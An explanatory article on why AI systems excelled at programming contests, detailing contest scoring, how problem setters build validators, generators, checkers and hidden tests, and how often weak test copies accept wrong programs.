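# Why AI mastered programming contests before real software engineering: the role of verification

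## Programming contests and the record of AI in them

In competitive programming, individuals or small teams receive a set of algorithmic problems, usually between five and a dozen, and have a few hours to write programs that solve them. A server runs each program on test data to check whether it is correct.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, began as a local event in North America in 1970 and held its first championship round in 1977. It now has more than 70,000 participants from over 3,100 universities. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school students, brought nearly 400 contestants to Tashkent in August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Codeforces, the best-known site for online contests, holds them weekly and had over 500,000 active users when Li, Choi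 and colleagues used it to test an AI system in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022).

That system finished slightly below the middle of the field. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were beating the world's best human contestants. AI progressed more slowly in ordinary software engineering, the work of building and changing large programs that people depend on. One possible explanation is that contests come with an unusually good way of checking answers.

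### What a contest problem asks for

A contest problem states its task exactly, down to the format of the input and the output. Li and colleagues reprint an example from Codeforces called Backspace. The input is two strings of lowercase letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* one letter at a time but may press the Backspace key in place of any letter. Backspace erases the last letter on the screen, or does nothing if the screen is empty. The program has to print YES if the typist can end up with *t*, and NO otherwise. If *s* is "ababa" and *t* is "ba", the answer is YES, because the typist can press Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters.

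The statement also limits each string to 100,000 letters and the program to two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. One run can contain many pairs of strings. These limits rule out the obvious program, which tries every pattern of Backspace presses. A string of *n* letters has 2ⁿ patterns, which is 32 for five letters, about a trillion for forty, and far too many to try for 100,000.

So the contestant has to notice that the problem is easy if one starts from the end. The program compares the last letters of *s* and *t*. If they match, it keeps them and moves one step left in both strings. If they differ, it drops the last letter of *s* and the letter before it, because pressing Backspace instead of typing the last letter erases the one before. If every letter of *t* is matched this way, the answer is YES. The program examines each letter at most once, so it can handle 100,000 letters quickly.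 Codeforces rates the problem as medium difficulty.

Contestants submit their programs to an online judge, a server that compiles each program, runs it on hidden tests under time and memory limits, compares its output with the expected output and returns a verdict. The problem statement includes a few sample tests, which are inputs with their answers, but contestants cannot see the hidden tests during the contest. They learn whether a submission passed, but not necessarily why it failed.

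The difference between the two sets of tests matters a good deal for everything that follows, and Backspace shows why. Its sample consists of four pairs:

| *s* | *t* | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ababa | ba | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES |

Suppose a contestant writes a program that prints YES whenever *t* appears inside *s* as an unbroken run of letters. The program gets all four pairs right but fails on others, such as "ab" and "a". It prints YES because "a" appears inside "ab", but the correct answer is NO, because pressing Backspace in place of "b" erases the "a". A hidden test containing that pair would expose the mistake.

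A verifier is any procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is correct, such as an online judge or a human reviewer who reads the code. Verifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept. If the hidden tests for Backspace included no pairs like "ab" and "a", the judge would accept the hurried contestant's program. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. Backspace allows the answer in any mix of capital and small letters, so a judge that required "YES" in capitals would reject a correct program that printed "Yes".

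### How contests turn verdicts into scores

The ICPC gives no partial credit. At the 2025 World Finals, each team of three had five hours, twelve problems and one shared computer, and a team solved a problem only when a submission passed every hidden test. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) summarises the ranking rule, under which teams rank by the number of problems solved and ties go to the team with less penalty time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 for every earlier wrong submission. A team that solves a problem at minute 90 on its third try takes on 130 minutes.

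In the 2025 standings listed by the results site CPHOF, St. Petersburg State University won with eleven problems solved and 1,478 penalty minutes. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University solved ten each, and Tokyo took second place because it had 1,116 penalty minutes to Beijing Jiaotong's 1,425. St. Petersburg won despite having the most penalty time of the three, because penalties only break ties.

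IOI scoring is more forgiving. Contestants work alone, over two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, for a maximum of 600, divided among subtasks with different limits on the input. A submission earns the points of each subtask whose tests it passes. An IOI version of Backspace might reserve some points for strings of at most ten letters, and the program that tries every pattern would earn them, since ten letters allow only 1,024 patterns. Contestants can submit up to 50 times per problem. About half of them receive medals, with gold for roughly the top twelfth, silver for the next sixth and bronze for the next quarter.

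In a Codeforces contest, competitors earn more points for harder problems and lose points for slowness and wrong submissions, but people quote the rating that carries over from one contest to the next. Li and colleagues liken this rating to the Elo score in chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and ratings rise or fall as results beat or miss such predictions. Codeforces rates problems on a similar scale, and the problem Backspace, for example, has a rating of 1500.

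### From the middle of the field to first place

Before AlphaCode, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, language models solved roughly 1% to 5% of the contest problems in existing datasets. Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. They simulated its participation by submitting its programs to Codeforces's own judge and working out where it would have placed. AlphaCode generated a very large number of programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the sample tests, and could submit at most ten of the rest.

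On average, AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, so a little over half the participants did better. Its rank ranged from the top 20.9% in its best contest to the top 73.9% in its worst. These results depend on an assumption about speed, because a late submission loses points and the time AlphaCode needed depended on how many chips it had. Its average rank would have been in the top 48.4% with the smallest possible time penalty and the top 77.2% with the largest. Most of the problems it solved were among the easier ones.

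Li and colleagues also estimated a Codeforces rating of 1238 for AlphaCode, within the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. That looks much better than 54.3%, probably because strong contestants enter more often, which makes the field in any one contest stronger than the list of recent users.

OpenAI's system at the 2024 IOI placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Ficek and colleagues describe that entry as a specialised model with a hand-built procedure around it, and note that a later OpenAI model, o3, passed the gold threshold within the official limit on submissions. At IOI 2025, an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level and the 98th percentile, with only five of the 330 human participants scoring higher.

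The ICPC World Finals followed about a month later, in Baku on September 4, 2025, with 139 teams. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that an advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the twelve problems. It ran remotely, started ten minutes after the students and had the same five hours. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes. Its penalty time of 677 minutes would have put it second, behind St. Petersburg and ahead of Tokyo. ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but did not examine the system that produced them.

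No university team solved Problem C, one of the ten. It asks how to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as fast as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or anything in between, so there are infinitely many settings and a program cannot try them all. Gemini's solution took more than recalling a textbook method. It assigns each reservoir a "priority value". For any set of priorities, dynamic programming (building up an answer from the answers to smaller problems) finds the best duct settings. The minimax theorem from game theory then turns the original question into a search for the priorities that constrain the flow most. The function being searched is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region, so the program can close in on the bottom by repeatedly narrowing the range.

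OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, one more than the best human team. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that the system had the same problem sheet and five-hour limit as the students and submitted directly to an official ICPC judge. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental model, and neither was trained specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5 found correct answers to eleven problems. The experimental model chose what to submit and solved the last problem on the ninth submission. A commenter under a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings was suspicious of the set-up, quoting a press release that said OpenAI's team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". A forum comment is weak evidence, and this one concerns the working conditions rather than the judge's verdicts.

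There is no 2026 ICPC result to compare with these. A July draft of ICPC's *Schedule of Events* (2026) still listed the next World Finals for November 19, 2026, in Dubai, but ICPC now gives the dates as April 4–9, 2027.

Two other contests took place in 2026. The World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invite a dozen of the world's strongest programmers. In July, an OpenAI system competed against them in an exhibition match at an event that OpenAI sponsored. It solved all five problems in the algorithm division and finished with 8,300 points, while the runner-up had 4,300. The system had no internet access. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) adds that the contest lasted seven hours and that two of the problems were solved only by the OpenAI system. The system also won the heuristic division, where programs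 compete for the best score on an open-ended task.

Two hours into the contest, the system had made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems, D and E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that six months earlier the company's systems could not have solved most of the set.

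In August, Ficek and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia ran their system on the IOI 2026 problems during the olympiad, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. The system worked within the contestants' time limits, without internet access and with the same 50 submissions per problem, using the scores it received to improve its later attempts. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. When the team later ran a more general version of the method five times on the same problems, the scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lead over the best human is therefore modest, and the weakest of those five runs would have finished just behind Xu.

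Equal time limits do not give AI systems and human contestants equal resources. Nvidia's run used up to 760 of the company's GB300 processors, and Ficek and colleagues themselves say it was not an equal-resource comparison with people. The record does show that AI systems can now solve, in a few hours, problems that the strongest human contestants cannot. According to Understanding AI, the AtCoder finals were probably the last time people had a realistic chance of beating the top models in a programming competition, but human programmers are not obsolete.

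AI could master programming contests before real software engineering because contest programming is unusual. The programs are short, and the problem statement contains everything the contestant needs to know. There are decades of old problems to learn from, and AlphaCode trained on more than 13,000 of them, with hundreds of human solutions to each. A machine can also mark any attempt without human judgment. How much of AI's earlier success in contests is due to this automatic checking?

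## How problem setters specify a problem and build its hidden tests

An online judge can mark a program in seconds because the problem setters have already settled what counts as a right answer. Contestants see a page of text and a few samples, but the setters also prepare a package of tests and helper programs. On Codeforces, they build this package in Polygon, a web system that the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, began writing in 2008. He reported in a later post that setters prepared more than 50,000 problems there in 2023.

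ICPC contests use a reduced version of a package format from Kattis, another online judge. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) requires only a settings file, a statement, one hidden test, one correct program and one program that checks the inputs, but a good contest problem includes much more than this minimum.

### The statement and the validator

The statement fixes the layout of the input and sets limits on everything in it. In Backspace, the problem about whether someone typing *s* can end up with *t*, the first line gives the number of pairs, from 1 to 100,000. Each string has between 1 and 100,000 lowercase letters, and all the strings in one input total at most 200,000 letters. Without the limit on the total, an input could contain 100,000 pairs of full-length strings, or 20 billion letters, which even the fast program could not read in two seconds.

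Contestants rely on these bounds. If the statement guarantees that *t* is never empty, a contestant can leave out the code for that case, and the judge might reject a correct program if a hidden test contained an empty *t*. So problem setters write a validator, a small program that reads each test and rejects any that breaks the rules in the statement.

A validator for Backspace would read a whole number, check that it lies between 1 and 100,000, and check that a line break follows. It would then read each string, check that it contains only lowercase letters and is neither empty nor too long, and add its length to a running total. It would reject the file if the total passed 200,000 or if anything followed the last string. Problem setters usually write validators with testlib, a C++ library that MikeMirzayanov describes as standard among setters around the world. Testlib has ready-made commands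 for nearly all of these steps, and a validator will reject a file over a single misplaced space. The testlib guide on Codeforces says that every problem on the site must have a validator, and it cites the 2007 ICPC World Finals as an example of experienced setters making mistakes.

Validators can contain mistakes too. In announcing a Polygon feature for testing them, Fefer_Ivan noted that most validators are simple, but some problem statements make promises that are hard to check, such as that every input has a solution. The feature lets problem setters store sample inputs marked valid or invalid, and Polygon checks that the validator classifies them correctly. Kattis added something similar to its problem format (Kattis, *Changelog*, 2025).

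Polygon also compares the bounds in the validator with those in the statement and warns the authors if they differ. MikeMirzayanov added this check after a mismatch affected a few contestants in a live round. It works only for simple constant bounds, so it would probably miss a mistake in Backspace's limit on the total length.

### Generating inputs and finding the right answers

A string of 100,000 letters is too long to type by hand, so problem setters write generators, programs that print tests. Random letters are easy to generate but test Backspace poorly. If *s* and *t* are random strings of ten letters, the answer is YES only if they are identical. The chance of that is one in 26¹⁰, or about one in 141 trillion, so a program that always printed NO would pass nearly every such test.

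A better generator creates *s*, simulates pressing Backspace at random places, and records the remaining text as *t*. The answer is then YES by construction. Changing one letter of *t* usually gives a pair that almost works, which helps catch programs that check too little. The generator also has to produce extreme cases: one-letter strings, strings of one repeated letter, a *t* longer than *s*, and pairs of the maximum allowed length.

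Polygon warns authors when no test reaches a stated bound. MikeMirzayanov explains that even the lower bound on the number of cases often matters, because the largest tests may be possible only when the input has a single case. In Backspace, for example, two strings of 100,000 letters use up the total limit of 200,000 letters, so they fit only in an input with one pair. Polygon also runs each generator more than once, a second apart, and compares the results to catch generators that print a different test each time.

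Li and colleagues reprint one of the hidden tests for Backspace. It has ten pairs, six of which have the answer YES. The hurried contestant's program, which prints YES whenever *t* appears in *s* as an unbroken run, gets nine pairs right, because in five of the six YES pairs *t* is the end of *s*. It fails on "wlclsnht" and "ct". The letters "ct" never appear side by side in *s*, but the typist can erase the other letters in pairs. The judge rejects a program for any wrong line, so this one failure is enough. More than a hundred tests follow this one.

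Each test also needs a correct answer, which problem setters get by running a reference solution, a program they trust, on the input and storing the output. Polygon generates the sample answers in the problem statement the same way, so they always match the tests. However, any mistake in the reference solution carries over to the judge.

Problem setters can guard against errors by having several people solve the problem separately and comparing their outputs. The sample package in Kattis' *Directory structure* includes four accepted programs, two in C++ and two in Java, named alex, paul, ragnar and tobi.

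Setters can also write a program so simple that it is hard to get wrong, even if it is slow, and compare its answers with the reference solution's. They call this stress testing. For Backspace, the simple program tries every pattern of key presses, which is quick when the strings are short. There are 510 strings of one to eight letters that use only *a* and *b*, which makes 260,100 pairs, and no pair needs more than 256 patterns, so a computer can check them all in seconds. Using two letters instead of 26 makes accidental matches common, and a faulty program is likely to fail on those.

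Solutions that agree on short strings may still make mistakes that appear only on full-size inputs, such as a total too large for the computer's number format. To look for these mistakes, problem setters have to rely on comparing several fast solutions.

### How bounds make efficiency testable

A judge can only run a program and time it, because it cannot tell from the code how the running time grows with the input. If the largest inputs are large enough, these timings distinguish efficient methods from inefficient ones.

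A third way to solve Backspace, besides trying every pattern and working from the end, is to fill in a grid. The cell in row *i* and column *j* records whether the first *i* letters of *s* can produce the first *j* letters of *t*. The cell is YES if letter *i* of *s* equals letter *j* of *t* and the cell for *i* − 1 and *j* − 1 is YES. It is also YES if the cell for *i* − 2 and *j* is YES, which covers pressing Backspace in place of letter *i*. (An empty *t* is always possible, because the typist can press nothing but Backspace.) The method is correct but slow, though nobody would notice the slowness on short strings.

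The times below assume a computer that carries out 500 million simple steps a second.

| Method | Steps for two strings of 10 letters | Steps for two strings of 100,000 letters | Time for the long strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every pattern | 1,024 patterns | A number with over 30,000 digits | Never finishes |
| Fill in the grid | 100 | 10 billion | 20 seconds |
| Work from the end | At most 10 | At most 100,000 | 0.0002 seconds |

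The grid method is quadratic, so doubling the length of both strings quadruples the work. A cruder quadratic method that compared every letter in the input with every other would need 40 billion steps. Working from the end is linear, so doubling the length only doubles the work. With a two-second limit, the ordinary grid program takes ten times too long, while the linear one finishes with time to spare.

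The separation is not perfect. Each cell of the grid holds only a yes or a no, so a skilled programmer can pack 64 of them into one machine word and update them together. That cuts 10 billion steps to about 156 million, which might well finish in time. To rule this out, a setter would have to raise the bounds. File names in Kattis's sample package suggest that the setters had this sort of trick in mind. Some of the programs that must be too slow are marked "sse", the name of a set of processor instructions that handle several numbers at once.

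Problem setters use deliberately bad programs like these to check their own tests. In the Kattis format, they sort the programs into folders by how each should fail. A program in the wrong-answer folder must give a wrong answer on at least one test, and one in the time-limit folder must run too long on at least one. If the hurried contestant's Backspace program were in the wrong-answer folder and passed every test, the setters would know that a test was missing. This method only shows that the tests catch mistakes somebody thought of.

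The slow programs also help to set the time limit. By default, Kattis requires the limit to be at least twice the running time of the slowest correct program, and programs that should fail for being too slow must take at least one and a half times the limit. With a two-second limit, correct programs must finish within one second and slow ones must take at least three. If the slowest correct program took 0.9 seconds and the slow one took 2.5, the limit would have to be at least 1.8 seconds and at most 1.67. No limit meets both conditions, so the problem setters would have to change the tests, the programs or the margins.

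The school olympiad also sets generous limits. Its contest rules give twice what the expected solution needs as an example of a typical limit (IOI, 2025). The margin keeps a contestant with the right idea from failing because of slightly clumsy code.

### Problems with more than one right answer

For Backspace, the judge can compare the program's output with the stored answers. The default comparison in the Kattis format splits both into words and compares them one by one, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. The judging notes from ICPC (2024) give a similar rule, under which "Yes" and "yes" are equivalent but "yse" is a wrong answer.

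Decimal answers need some tolerance, because two correct programs may round differently. If *s* is the contestant's number, *a* the stored answer and ε the tolerance, an absolute tolerance accepts *s* when |*s* − *a*| ≤ ε, and a relative tolerance accepts it when |*s* − *a*| ≤ ε|*a*|. For example, if ε is one millionth and the stored answer is two million, the relative tolerance allows an error of 2. When a problem sets both tolerances, the contestant's number has to satisfy only one.

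Many problems have several quite different right answers. If the task is to find a shortest route through a maze, there may be thousands of equally short routes, and the reference solution finds only one. For such problems, the problem setters write a checker, a program that takes the input, the contestant's output and the reference output, and determines whether the contestant's output is correct. For the maze, the checker would follow the contestant's route, confirm that it never crosses a wall, and compare its length with the reference route's.

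Many problems accept more than one correct output. Among 117 Codeforces problems that Li and colleagues used to develop AlphaCode, about a quarter seemed to do so, judging by how often correct human programs disagreed. Some checkers are substantial programs. Fefer_Ivan reports that the checker for a problem about merging two decks of cards needed a Cartesian tree, a fairly advanced data structure. Fefer_Ivan also warns that problem setters often neglect to test their checkers, and that mistakes in them often have serious consequences.

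In the Kattis format, a checker exits with code 42 if the output is correct and 43 if it is wrong. Any other code means the checker has malfunctioned. Programs that crash often exit with code 1, so using 42 and 43 helps prevent a checker's crash from being mistaken for a verdict.

### Hacking

Codeforces also gets tests from its contestants. Under the original rules, which MikeMirzayanov posted on the site as preliminary, contestants were divided into rooms of about 20. During the contest, the judge ran each program on only a few preliminary tests, usually two to ten, which left out many of the difficult cases. A contestant whose program passed could lock the problem. After that, they could no longer submit to it, but they could read the programs of others in the room and try to break them by submitting an input, which the site calls hacking.

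Someone who opened the hurried contestant's Backspace program, for example, could submit the pair "ab" and "a". Codeforces first runs the validator, so that nobody can win by submitting an illegal input. It then compares the program's output with the reference answer. A successful hack earned 100 points and a failed one lost 50, so an attempt raised a contestant's score on average if the chance of success was better than one in three. The contestant whose program was hacked lost the points for the problem, but could fix the program and resubmit it unless they had locked the problem too. After the contest, the site ran all surviving programs on the full set of tests.

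Hacking is valuable because the attacker can build an input to expose a real mistake, which the problem setters' own wrong programs lack. Contestants who lose points because of a false negative will usually protest, but those who gain from a false positive have no reason to mention it. Hacking gives someone else a reason to look for the false positive by awarding points for finding it.

The practice has since changed. Um_nik, a well-known contestant and problem setter, reports that a coordinator said the preliminary tests should now be the same as the final ones, which leaves less to hack during a round. Educational rounds instead have a 12-hour period after the contest when participants can hack any solution they want (awoo, 2023). The site then reruns all submissions with the new tests added, according to a user guide by qwexd.

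For most other rounds, Codeforces introduced a week after the contest when higher-rated users can hack solutions. It adds successful hacks to the problem's permanent tests but doesn't change the contest verdicts. Comments under that announcement contain some direct evidence of weak tests. One user had broken many accepted solutions to a single problem the day after a round. Another resubmitted a program that had passed in a contest and this time got a wrong-answer verdict.

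Hacking doesn't catch errors in the reference solution, because that solution supplies the expected answer to each hack. Commenters pointed this out immediately. One suggested looking for inputs on which the authors' and testers' programs give different answers, but only a person can then decide which program is right.

### When official judging fails

In September 2025, two hours into the three-hour Codeforces Round 1048, the organisers discovered that a problem statement did not say that one of the problem's two operations could be applied at most once. wjy666, one of the authors, announced that the round would be unrated, meaning that its results would not change anyone's rating.

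The authors had stress-tested the problem, and maomao90, who took the blame for suggesting a late change to it, explained why the tests had missed the error. The slow program looked for three numbers in decreasing order instead of carrying out the operations step by step. The team had already tested this shortcut on an easier problem in the set. Removing the condition made the shortcut invalid, but the slow program still used it, so the comparison revealed no error. A slow program is a good check only if it follows the statement literally, because one that relies on the authors' reasoning can repeat their mistakes.

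Sometimes the organisers do not know a correct solution themselves. After Round 637, in 2020, somebody found a mistake in the main solution to one of the hardest problems, and the round had also had a faulty checker. In *About the Codeforces Round #637*, Ivan admitted that the organisers no longer knew a correct solution and asked readers for one. The organisers made the upper division unrated and let the lower division's results stand. In an older case, Agapov also asked the public for a correct solution. Nobody produced one within 24 hours, and the upper division of that round also became unrated.

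Other failures are more mundane. About three hours before an educational round in 2023, BledDest noticed that the answers to one problem were off by one. BledDest corrected the reference solution in Polygon, but the saved version did not include the correction, and the round started with the wrong answers. In Educational Round 73, a bug in a checker led to wrong verdicts. *Issue of Educational Codeforces Round 73* (awoo, 2019) recounts that neither the author nor the reviewers had seen the bug, and that the compiler gave no warning even on strict settings. Tests can also contain illegal inputs. According to a commenter under a post by I_am_Polish_Girl, the organisers of Round 891 removed tests containing a forbidden zero and rejudged all submissions. In 2026 the setter of Round 1098 apologised on Codeforces for, among other things, a time limit that was too tight.

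Most of these errors were discovered within hours because thousands of people were working on the same problem and had a reason to object. The list therefore consists largely of failures that hurt contestants, and it cannot show how many wrong programs passed unnoticed.

How organisers respond to an error depends on when they find it. If they can correct the tests or the checker, they rejudge the submissions. If the error has already wasted contestants' time, as a misleading problem statement does, rejudging cannot make up for it, and the fairest remaining option is to cancel the rating changes.

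The IOI awards medals, so it cannot just declare a contest unrated. Under its rules, the scientific committee is to try to fix faulty test data and regrade everyone as quickly as possible, and it may grant extra time if the problem surfaces late, especially in the last two hours. Contestants can ask about an unclear statement during the contest, but only through yes-or-no questions. Afterwards the organisers release the tests, and team leaders can appeal.

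The olympiad treats weak tests differently from invalid ones. Its scientific committee, the ISC, corrects any test that contradicts the statement and rejudges all solutions, but otherwise keeps rejudging to a minimum. Under the 2025 rules, it may add tests only if the existing ones differ significantly from what it intended before the contest, for instance because someone uploaded the wrong files. So a wrong program that passes the intended tests will usually keep its points. The olympiad accepts some false positives to avoid changing the standard after contestants have finished.

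The rules also forbid contestants to work out the hidden tests from the judge's feedback and tailor a program to them. The organisers identify such a program by asking whether it would do significantly worse on an equivalent set of tests, such as one made by the same generator with a different random seed. A fixed set of tests cannot show by itself whether a program was tailored to it.

### Why contests can afford all this

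This much checking is practical because each submission is so small. An IOI submission is typically a single C++ file of at most 50 kilobytes. It may not open files or use the network, and it exchanges data only through the interface in the problem statement. The Kattis format lets the judge assume that a program will behave the same way each time it gets the same input. A test can therefore be as simple as an input file and an answer file, with no need to set up a database, simulate a user or wait for another company's server.

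Running the tests also takes little computing time. A hundred tests, each with a two-second limit, take at most 200 seconds on one processor, and most programs finish far sooner. Writing the problem and its tests takes much more effort, but the setters do it once for a contest that may have thousands of entrants, and the problem then remains available for practice.

The judge checks a program's output for each input, not whether the code is readable or easy to extend, because nobody will have to maintain it. In a software project, people do have to maintain the code, and the requirements are often vague, so test writers would first have to agree on what the program should do.

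The parts of a contest problem are now so standard that AI can draft them. In 2026, a Codeforces user, 7oSkaaa, published a tool that produces a complete package for Polygon, with a statement, validator, generator and checker, correct solutions in two languages, a deliberately slow program and a deliberately wrong one. Problems could take much less work to prepare this way, but the tool weakens the protection of having different people solve the problem separately. A model that misunderstands the task could build the same mistake into both the fast program and the slow one, and their answers would then agree, as those of the fast and slow programs did in Round 1048.

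## How often wrong programs pass the tests

The setters' tests mostly stay on the judge's server. A research team that wants to mark millions of AI-written programs cannot send them all to a public website, so it runs them on a copy of the tests. When researchers report that a model solved an old contest problem, they often mean that its program passed such a copy, and many copies are much weaker than the originals.

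### The official judge and its copies

Codeforces publishes its tests after a contest, but Li and colleagues note that it cuts off any test longer than about 400 characters. For Backspace, researchers would be unable to copy any test with long strings, so the ordinary grid program would pass every test they could copy, even though it is too slow for the real judge.

Li and colleagues ran into this difficulty while building CodeContests, the collection of 13,610 contest problems on which they trained and tested AlphaCode. They could copy an average of about 13 hidden tests for each of the 117 problems they set aside for development, whereas Backspace has more than a hundred.

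*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gathered problems from 13 contest sites and found that the human-written tests for most of the problems are proprietary and can't be downloaded.

Researchers can measure the quality of a copy of the official judge by comparing its verdicts with the official ones. The official judge's own error rate is much harder to establish, because they have no similar standard to compare it with. AlphaCode's ranking on Codeforces does not depend on any copy, because its programs went to the official judge.

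### What a pass is worth

Two rates measure how often tests let wrong programs through, and they can be very different. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of wrong programs that pass. The false discovery rate is the share of passing programs that are wrong.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs for one problem, 100 of them are correct, and the tests accept every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 99 of the 9,900 wrong programs pass, along with the 100 correct ones. The false positive rate is 1%, but the false discovery rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong, is 99 out of 199, or about half.

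The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *p* be the share of programs that are correct before testing. Out of *N* programs, *pN* are correct and pass, while (1 − *p*)*fN* are wrong and pass anyway. Dividing the correct passes by all passes gives a case of Bayes' theorem:

P(correct given pass) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The false discovery rate is one minus this. The table gives the share of passing programs that are correct.

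| Programs correct before testing | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 91.7% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 91.0% | 50.3% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of wrong programs that pass. If *f* is 1%, the multiplier is 100, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into 100 to 99. If the tests also reject a share *n* of correct programs, the multiplier falls to (1 − *n*)/*f*.

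So a pass is weaker evidence of correctness on a harder problem, even if the tests are just as good, because fewer of the attempts are correct to begin with. Data from He and colleagues show this. They had three language models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems and obtained official verdicts by submitting the programs to Codeforces or running tests that AtCoder had released. Then they ran the same programs on the tests from CodeContests. For the AtCoder problems, they had to rebuild such tests using Li and colleagues' method. The table shows the share of passing programs that were wrong, for the strongest and weakest of the three models. Programs that were too slow count as wrong, as they do on a real judge. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese contest site, and level 1 is for beginners.

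| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.4% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 89.2% |

Both models faced the same tests on the same problems, so the gap in false positive rates between the rows must come from the programs they wrote. The small Qwen model presumably wrote fewer correct ones, which lowers *p*. Another cause, according to He and colleagues, is that less skilled programmers more often write programs that are logically right but too slow, and small tests miss those. Running out of time accounted for 30.0% of the models' wrong programs, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human programs in a separate sample.

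### AlphaCode's audit

In 2022, Li and colleagues checked by hand how many of their model's passing programs were correct. A fairly small version of the model wrote a million programs per problem. From the problems it had apparently solved, they picked 50 at random and examined one passing program for each. They did the same with two older datasets, APPS (a large collection of problems and tests from contest sites) and HumanEval (164 short exercises with handwritten tests).

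| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests, copied tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after repair | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The figures in the third column are false discovery rates, the share of passing programs that were wrong, although Li and colleagues call them false positive rates. They examined only programs that had passed. The two rates differ greatly here because the model made so many attempts. If one program in 10,000 were correct, tests that let through only one wrong program in about 6,000 would produce a false discovery rate of 62%.

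The team repaired CodeContests by mutating its existing tests to make new ones. Their program flipped bits in binary inputs, raised or lowered numbers by small amounts, and swapped or changed letters in strings. It then ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept the input only if all 30 gave the same output, which became the expected answer. For each problem, the program stopped after 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time. It produced fewer than 200 tests for 6.3% of the problems, because their input formats were too complicated.

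The team also filtered the development and evaluation sets, keeping only problems with at least five hidden or generated tests and at least two different answers among them, so that a program could not pass by always printing NO. The fall from 62% to 4% reflects both the new tests and this filtering.

The repaired tests still let many slow programs through. Of the programs that passed, 46% were still wrong or too slow, including 42% of all passing programs that gave right answers but took too long. Much of this is probably because the team made the new tests by mutating existing ones, and changing a letter in a short string leaves it short. If a copied Backspace test has two strings of 200 letters, its mutated versions will be about the same size, and the grid program needs only 40,000 steps for them.

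These percentages are rough. The 4% is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The comparison with the older datasets is also uneven, because the model had a million attempts per problem on CodeContests but 10,000 on APPS and 200 on HumanEval. More attempts mean more chances for a wrong program to pass the tests, so the comparison probably understates how much better the repaired tests are.

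In their introduction, He and colleagues repeat Li and colleagues' figures of 60% for APPS and 46% for CodeContests, but mistakenly describe the whole 46% as slow programs. They also ran an independent experiment. On average across the difficulty levels, 15% of GPT-4o's passing programs and 48% of the small Qwen model's were wrong or too slow according to the official verdicts.

### Tests that break the rules

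The repair had another flaw, which the audit could not have revealed because it covered only programs that passed. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote validators for the CodeContests problems, ran them on the dataset's 1.18 million generated tests, and found that only 67.1% of the tests were legal inputs.

Agreement among correct programs does not prevent this, because they can all give the same output for an input that breaks the problem's rules. Suppose a mutation changes the number of pairs at the start of a Backspace test from 4 to 5, but the file still contains only four pairs. A C++ program will often continue past the end of the file and print a fifth answer, while a Python program usually crashes. If the 30 chosen programs all behaved alike, the test would be kept, and correct programs that behaved differently would fail it.

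Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such tests by running 1.72 million human submissions, each with a known verdict, on 10,166 problems. On over 4,000 of the problems, the CodeContests tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs. The researchers blame the illegal inputs and the lack of checkers, which are needed when a problem has several right answers. Missing checkers probably don't explain all of this, since only about a quarter of contest problems seem to need one.

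Their replacement, CodeContests+, copies the way human problem setters work. One AI agent reads the problem, tries to guess contestants' mistakes, and writes a generator with about 20 commands for producing different kinds of input. Another agent writes a validator. When the validator rejects an input, the first agent receives the reason and corrects its generator. A correct solution supplies the expected outputs, and another agent writes the checkers. The system tests each validator on the sample inputs to catch any that are too strict, but it has no automatic way to catch one that fails to enforce a rule in the problem statement.

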